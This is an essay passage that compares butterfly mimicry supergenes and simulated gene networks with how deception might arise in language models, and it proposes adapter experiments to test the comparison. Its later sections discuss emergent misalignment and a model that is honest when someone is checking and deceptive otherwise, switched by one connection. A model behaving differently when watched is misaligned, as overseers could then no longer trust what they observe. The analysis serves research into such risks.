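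*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) explains how selection can arrive at such weights by trial and error. A mutation slightly changes one connection, and selection keeps the change if the resulting pattern is better. Neural network training usually uses the network's errors to calculate which way to move each weight. The two methods push a weight in the same direction, at least when each change affects one connection. The similarity applies better to Fisher's small refinements than to a large first mutation.

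In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated insect-like creatures with four features, such as front wings and antennae. Each feature is controlled by four traits, which together have 16 possible settings. Only two of these settings are ever useful, and they are exact opposites. The useful settings combine into eight target creatures, and selection alternated between three of them.

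The outcome depended on how fast the target changed. The network settled on a single compromise when the target changed every two generations, and stored only the first target when it changed every four million generations. At a rate in between, the network stored all three targets and also produced, less often, three others that selection had never favoured. When selection also favoured networks with few connections, the network produced all eight.

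### A switch with four outputs

A smaller example separates the switch from the weights it acts through. Suppose that a switch s controls four parts of a wing, each of which has two forms, + and −. The form of each part is

sign(w × s),

where w is that part's weight. If the weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1, setting s to +1 gives + − + −, and setting it to −1 gives − + − +. One change reverses all four parts together. Simulated hosts and parasites in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* evolved something similar. Under strong selection, both came to alternate between one pattern of gene activity and roughly its opposite.

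Random weights would also let one flip reverse all four parts, but the result would match a particular model only one time in 16. With n parts, the chance is 1 in 2ⁿ, which for 20 parts is about one in a million. The flip therefore explains why the parts change together, but whether they change into something useful depends on the weights, which were in place before the flip.

The number of attempts needed to set the weights depends on whether partial improvements help. Suppose 10 of 20 weights are wrong, each mutation reverses one weight at random, and selection keeps every improvement. Correcting all the weights then takes about 59 mutations on average. If only the complete pattern is useful, selection cannot guide the search, and drawing whole sets of weights at random would take about a million tries. Mimicry probably falls between these extremes, because a slight likeness may give no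 protection while a rough one gives some.

The example also needs a correction to resemble real genes. Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020) point out in *Phenotypes to remember* that a gene's activity cannot be negative, so its states are closer to 0 and 1 than to −1 and +1. A switch at 0 sends no signal, so the ordinary pattern has to come from other inputs. In the table below, each part's form is the sign of the total input it receives.

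| Part of the wing | Weight from the switch | Other inputs | Switch off (0) | Switch on (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | − | + |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | + | − |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | − | + |
| 4 | −2 | +1 | + | − |
| 5 | 0 | +1 | + | + |

This version is closer to *doublesex*, since females without the early burst develop the male-like pattern. It can also include a part that stays the same in both morphs, and modifiers that act only in mimics, because the switch's weights have no effect when it is off. Szilágyi and colleagues make the more general point that connections from inactive genes can vary freely, so many different networks produce the same pattern.

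### One mutation after long preparation

The clearest simulation of a prepared switch is in Crombach and Hogeweg's *Evolution of Evolvability in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2008). They let populations evolve towards a target pattern of 20 kinds of gene, some on and some off, and occasionally swapped it for a second target that differed in nine of them. The organisms could not sense the swap, so only mutations could change their pattern.

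At first the populations adapted slowly and did not quite reach the targets. In 11 of 15 runs, they eventually evolved a gene whose duplication or loss moved the whole network from one target towards the other. In one individual, from a run with 191 target swaps, deleting a single copy of this gene turned four kinds of gene off and five on within four rounds of updating. Most mutations still had no effect, so the network had become very sensitive to only a few changes.

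In a sense, the last deletion created a pattern of nine coordinated changes, but only because long selection for both patterns had prepared the network. Someone who saw only that deletion might conclude that one mutation explained the whole pattern. Punnett saw a similarly simple switch in Fryer's crosses and inferred that the history behind it was also simple.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found the same kind of preparation in logic circuits and folded RNA molecules. They changed the goal of the circuits every 20 generations, always combining the same smaller tasks in different ways. One or two mutations were then usually enough to adapt a circuit or molecule to the new goal, while populations that had evolved towards one fixed goal needed about five times as many. This preparation helped only when the new goal was made of familiar parts. When the goal was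 picked at random, the prepared populations adapted no faster than the others, and sometimes more slowly.

Some living species also carry stored patterns. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes how researchers induced a caste of "supersoldiers" in several species of *Pheidole* ants in the laboratory. The ants' ancestors had apparently kept the ability to produce them for 45–60 million years without using it.

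These results do not show that the first butterfly mimic had a stored pattern to recall. Selection in the simulations had favoured both patterns many times, whereas nothing suggests that the ancestors of *P. polytes* had repeatedly been mimics. Those ancestors did have genes that already shaped wings and differences between the sexes. A new burst of *doublesex* expression may have combined the effects of these genes in a way that had never been under selection. If so, there is less reason to expect that the first mimic closely resembled its model.

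### What carries over to language models

No published work seems to compare mimicry supergenes with deception in language models, although a search limited to arXiv could have missed some. The nearest papers are *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024), which concerns signals between artificial agents, and *Deep learning on butterfly phenotypes tests evolution's oldest mathematical model* (2019), which uses a neural network to study butterflies. The claims below about language models are therefore inferred from two separate bodies of research.

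The best-supported similarity is that a small change can redirect existing mechanisms. Wing mimicry reuses old developmental genes, and narrow fine-tuning strengthens features the model already had, such as the toxic persona feature. In both cases, the size of the last change is a poor measure of how complicated its effects can be.

Language models may even fit the simulations better than butterflies do. During training, a model repeatedly has to predict the words of both honest and dishonest speakers, which is more like alternating between two targets than anything known about the ancestors of *P. polytes*. This gives a reason to expect that a small update could make a model write like a liar. There is less reason to think that training text prepares a model to pursue a deception over many conversations, which takes more than writing like a liar.

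A single direction that turns misalignment on does not show that one training step built the capacity for it, just as a simple switch between butterfly morphs reveals little about how the pattern evolved. Behaviour can also change suddenly even if the capacity for it developed slowly, because the slow part may already be over.

### Where the likeness fails

Much of this subject concerns how recombination can break up good combinations of gene variants when butterflies breed. Watson and colleagues distinguish connections that make traits vary together from arrangements that make them inherited together, and an inversion is the second kind. Neural networks don't need such an arrangement, because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the trained weights at once, and copying a network copies every weight. Recombination would matter only if developers mixed the weights of different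 networks.

The compactness of a butterfly's switch is therefore a poor guide to where deception might be found in a network. Tight linkage and Turner's sieve explain why the differences between morphs gather in one part of a chromosome, but they give no reason to expect a trained behaviour to gather in one matrix. A rank-one adapter is compact because researchers allow nothing else to change, and ordinary training could spread the same behaviour across the whole network.

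*Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* extends the learning comparison to the position of genes, with the slogan "genes that function together locate together". Its example is a row of neighbouring bacterial genes that the cell copies together. This is the closest the comparison comes to supergenes, but it fits the butterflies badly because the genes in *P. dardanus* and *H. numata* were neighbours long before the morphs existed.

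Gradient descent also differs from mutation because it uses the error to choose the direction of each change. The one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 parts right applies to random weights. If a training example reveals the error in every part, gradient descent can push all 20 weights in the right direction in one step. So if training rewards a coordinated pattern, the low odds of it arising by accident are no reason to think the network won't learn it.

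Another difference is that ordinary training works on one set of weights, not a population of competing forms, so it has no counterpart to Haldane's sieve. A Batesian mimic also loses protection as it becomes common, and ordinary training would have something similar only if graders became more suspicious as false answers became more frequent. Some methods do use populations. *EIGEN* (2018), for example, evolves a population of network designs, but it uses "mimicry" to mean making weaker networks imitate the outputs of a stronger one, which does not involve deception.

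The most important difference is that a wing pattern is fixed once the butterfly emerges. It deceives a bird without any information about the bird, whereas strategic deception depends on who is watching and what they are likely to check. In the four-part example, a fixed s gives the same pattern in every situation. For a network to be honest under observation and deceptive otherwise, s has to follow another signal, o, which is +1 when somebody is checking and −1 when nobody is:

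s = sign(k × o), with k above zero.

If the network already computes o for some other purpose, one new connection from o to s could be enough. In principle, a rank-one update could add that connection, because the strength of its effect depends on the input. If the network does not compute o, training has to create that computation too, and a small change is much less likely to succeed. So whether a small change could produce strategic deception depends partly on what the network can already detect about its situation, which we can't learn from butterfly genetics.

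Simulated gene networks that respond to their surroundings resemble neural networks more closely than butterfly wings do. Draghi and Whitlock (2012) found that when such networks are selected for their responses, mutations tend to change two traits together, provided the best values of the two traits also vary together. Training a neural network to adapt its behaviour might likewise make it easier to change in a coordinated way. However, the simulated populations that could respond to their surroundings did not evolve much faster under selection.

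Sensing a change does not guarantee a reliable switch either. In *Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells*, simulated cells evolved in an environment that changed every 1,000 generations, and they could sense the effects of the change. The population failed at least once to readapt in time in 52% of the runs with one new environment and 75% of those with another.

### Does the comparison add anything?

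Someone who studies language models could reasonably object that the comparison with butterflies is unnecessary, because researchers can experiment on networks directly. Even the warning that a necessary part may not be sufficient follows from logic alone.

The objection is right as far as evidence goes. No result about *doublesex* makes it more or less likely that a particular language model will deceive people, and where a direct experiment contradicts the comparison, we should trust the experiment. The mathematical similarity doesn't change this, because the equations describe very simple networks. A language model has a far more complicated structure, and Szilágyi and colleagues found that just replacing −1 and +1 with 0 and 1 changed how their networks behaved.

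The comparison is more useful for suggesting experiments. Geneticists learned much by putting the same mimetic allele into different genetic backgrounds, as when Clarke and Sheppard crossed *P. dardanus* morphs into populations that lacked them. A similar experiment on a language model would save copies at many stages of pre-training and train a rank-one adapter for each copy on the same bad advice. If the adapter only redirects mechanisms the model already has, it should have little effect on early copies and a broad effect on late ones.

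Early copies also write badly, which could itself explain a weak effect. Researchers would need a control, such as an equally small adapter that teaches a formal tone. If the formal tone spread to unrelated subjects at a much earlier stage of training than misalignment did, this would suggest that misalignment depends on machinery that forms later. If both spread at the same stage, the model's general command of language would be the simpler explanation.
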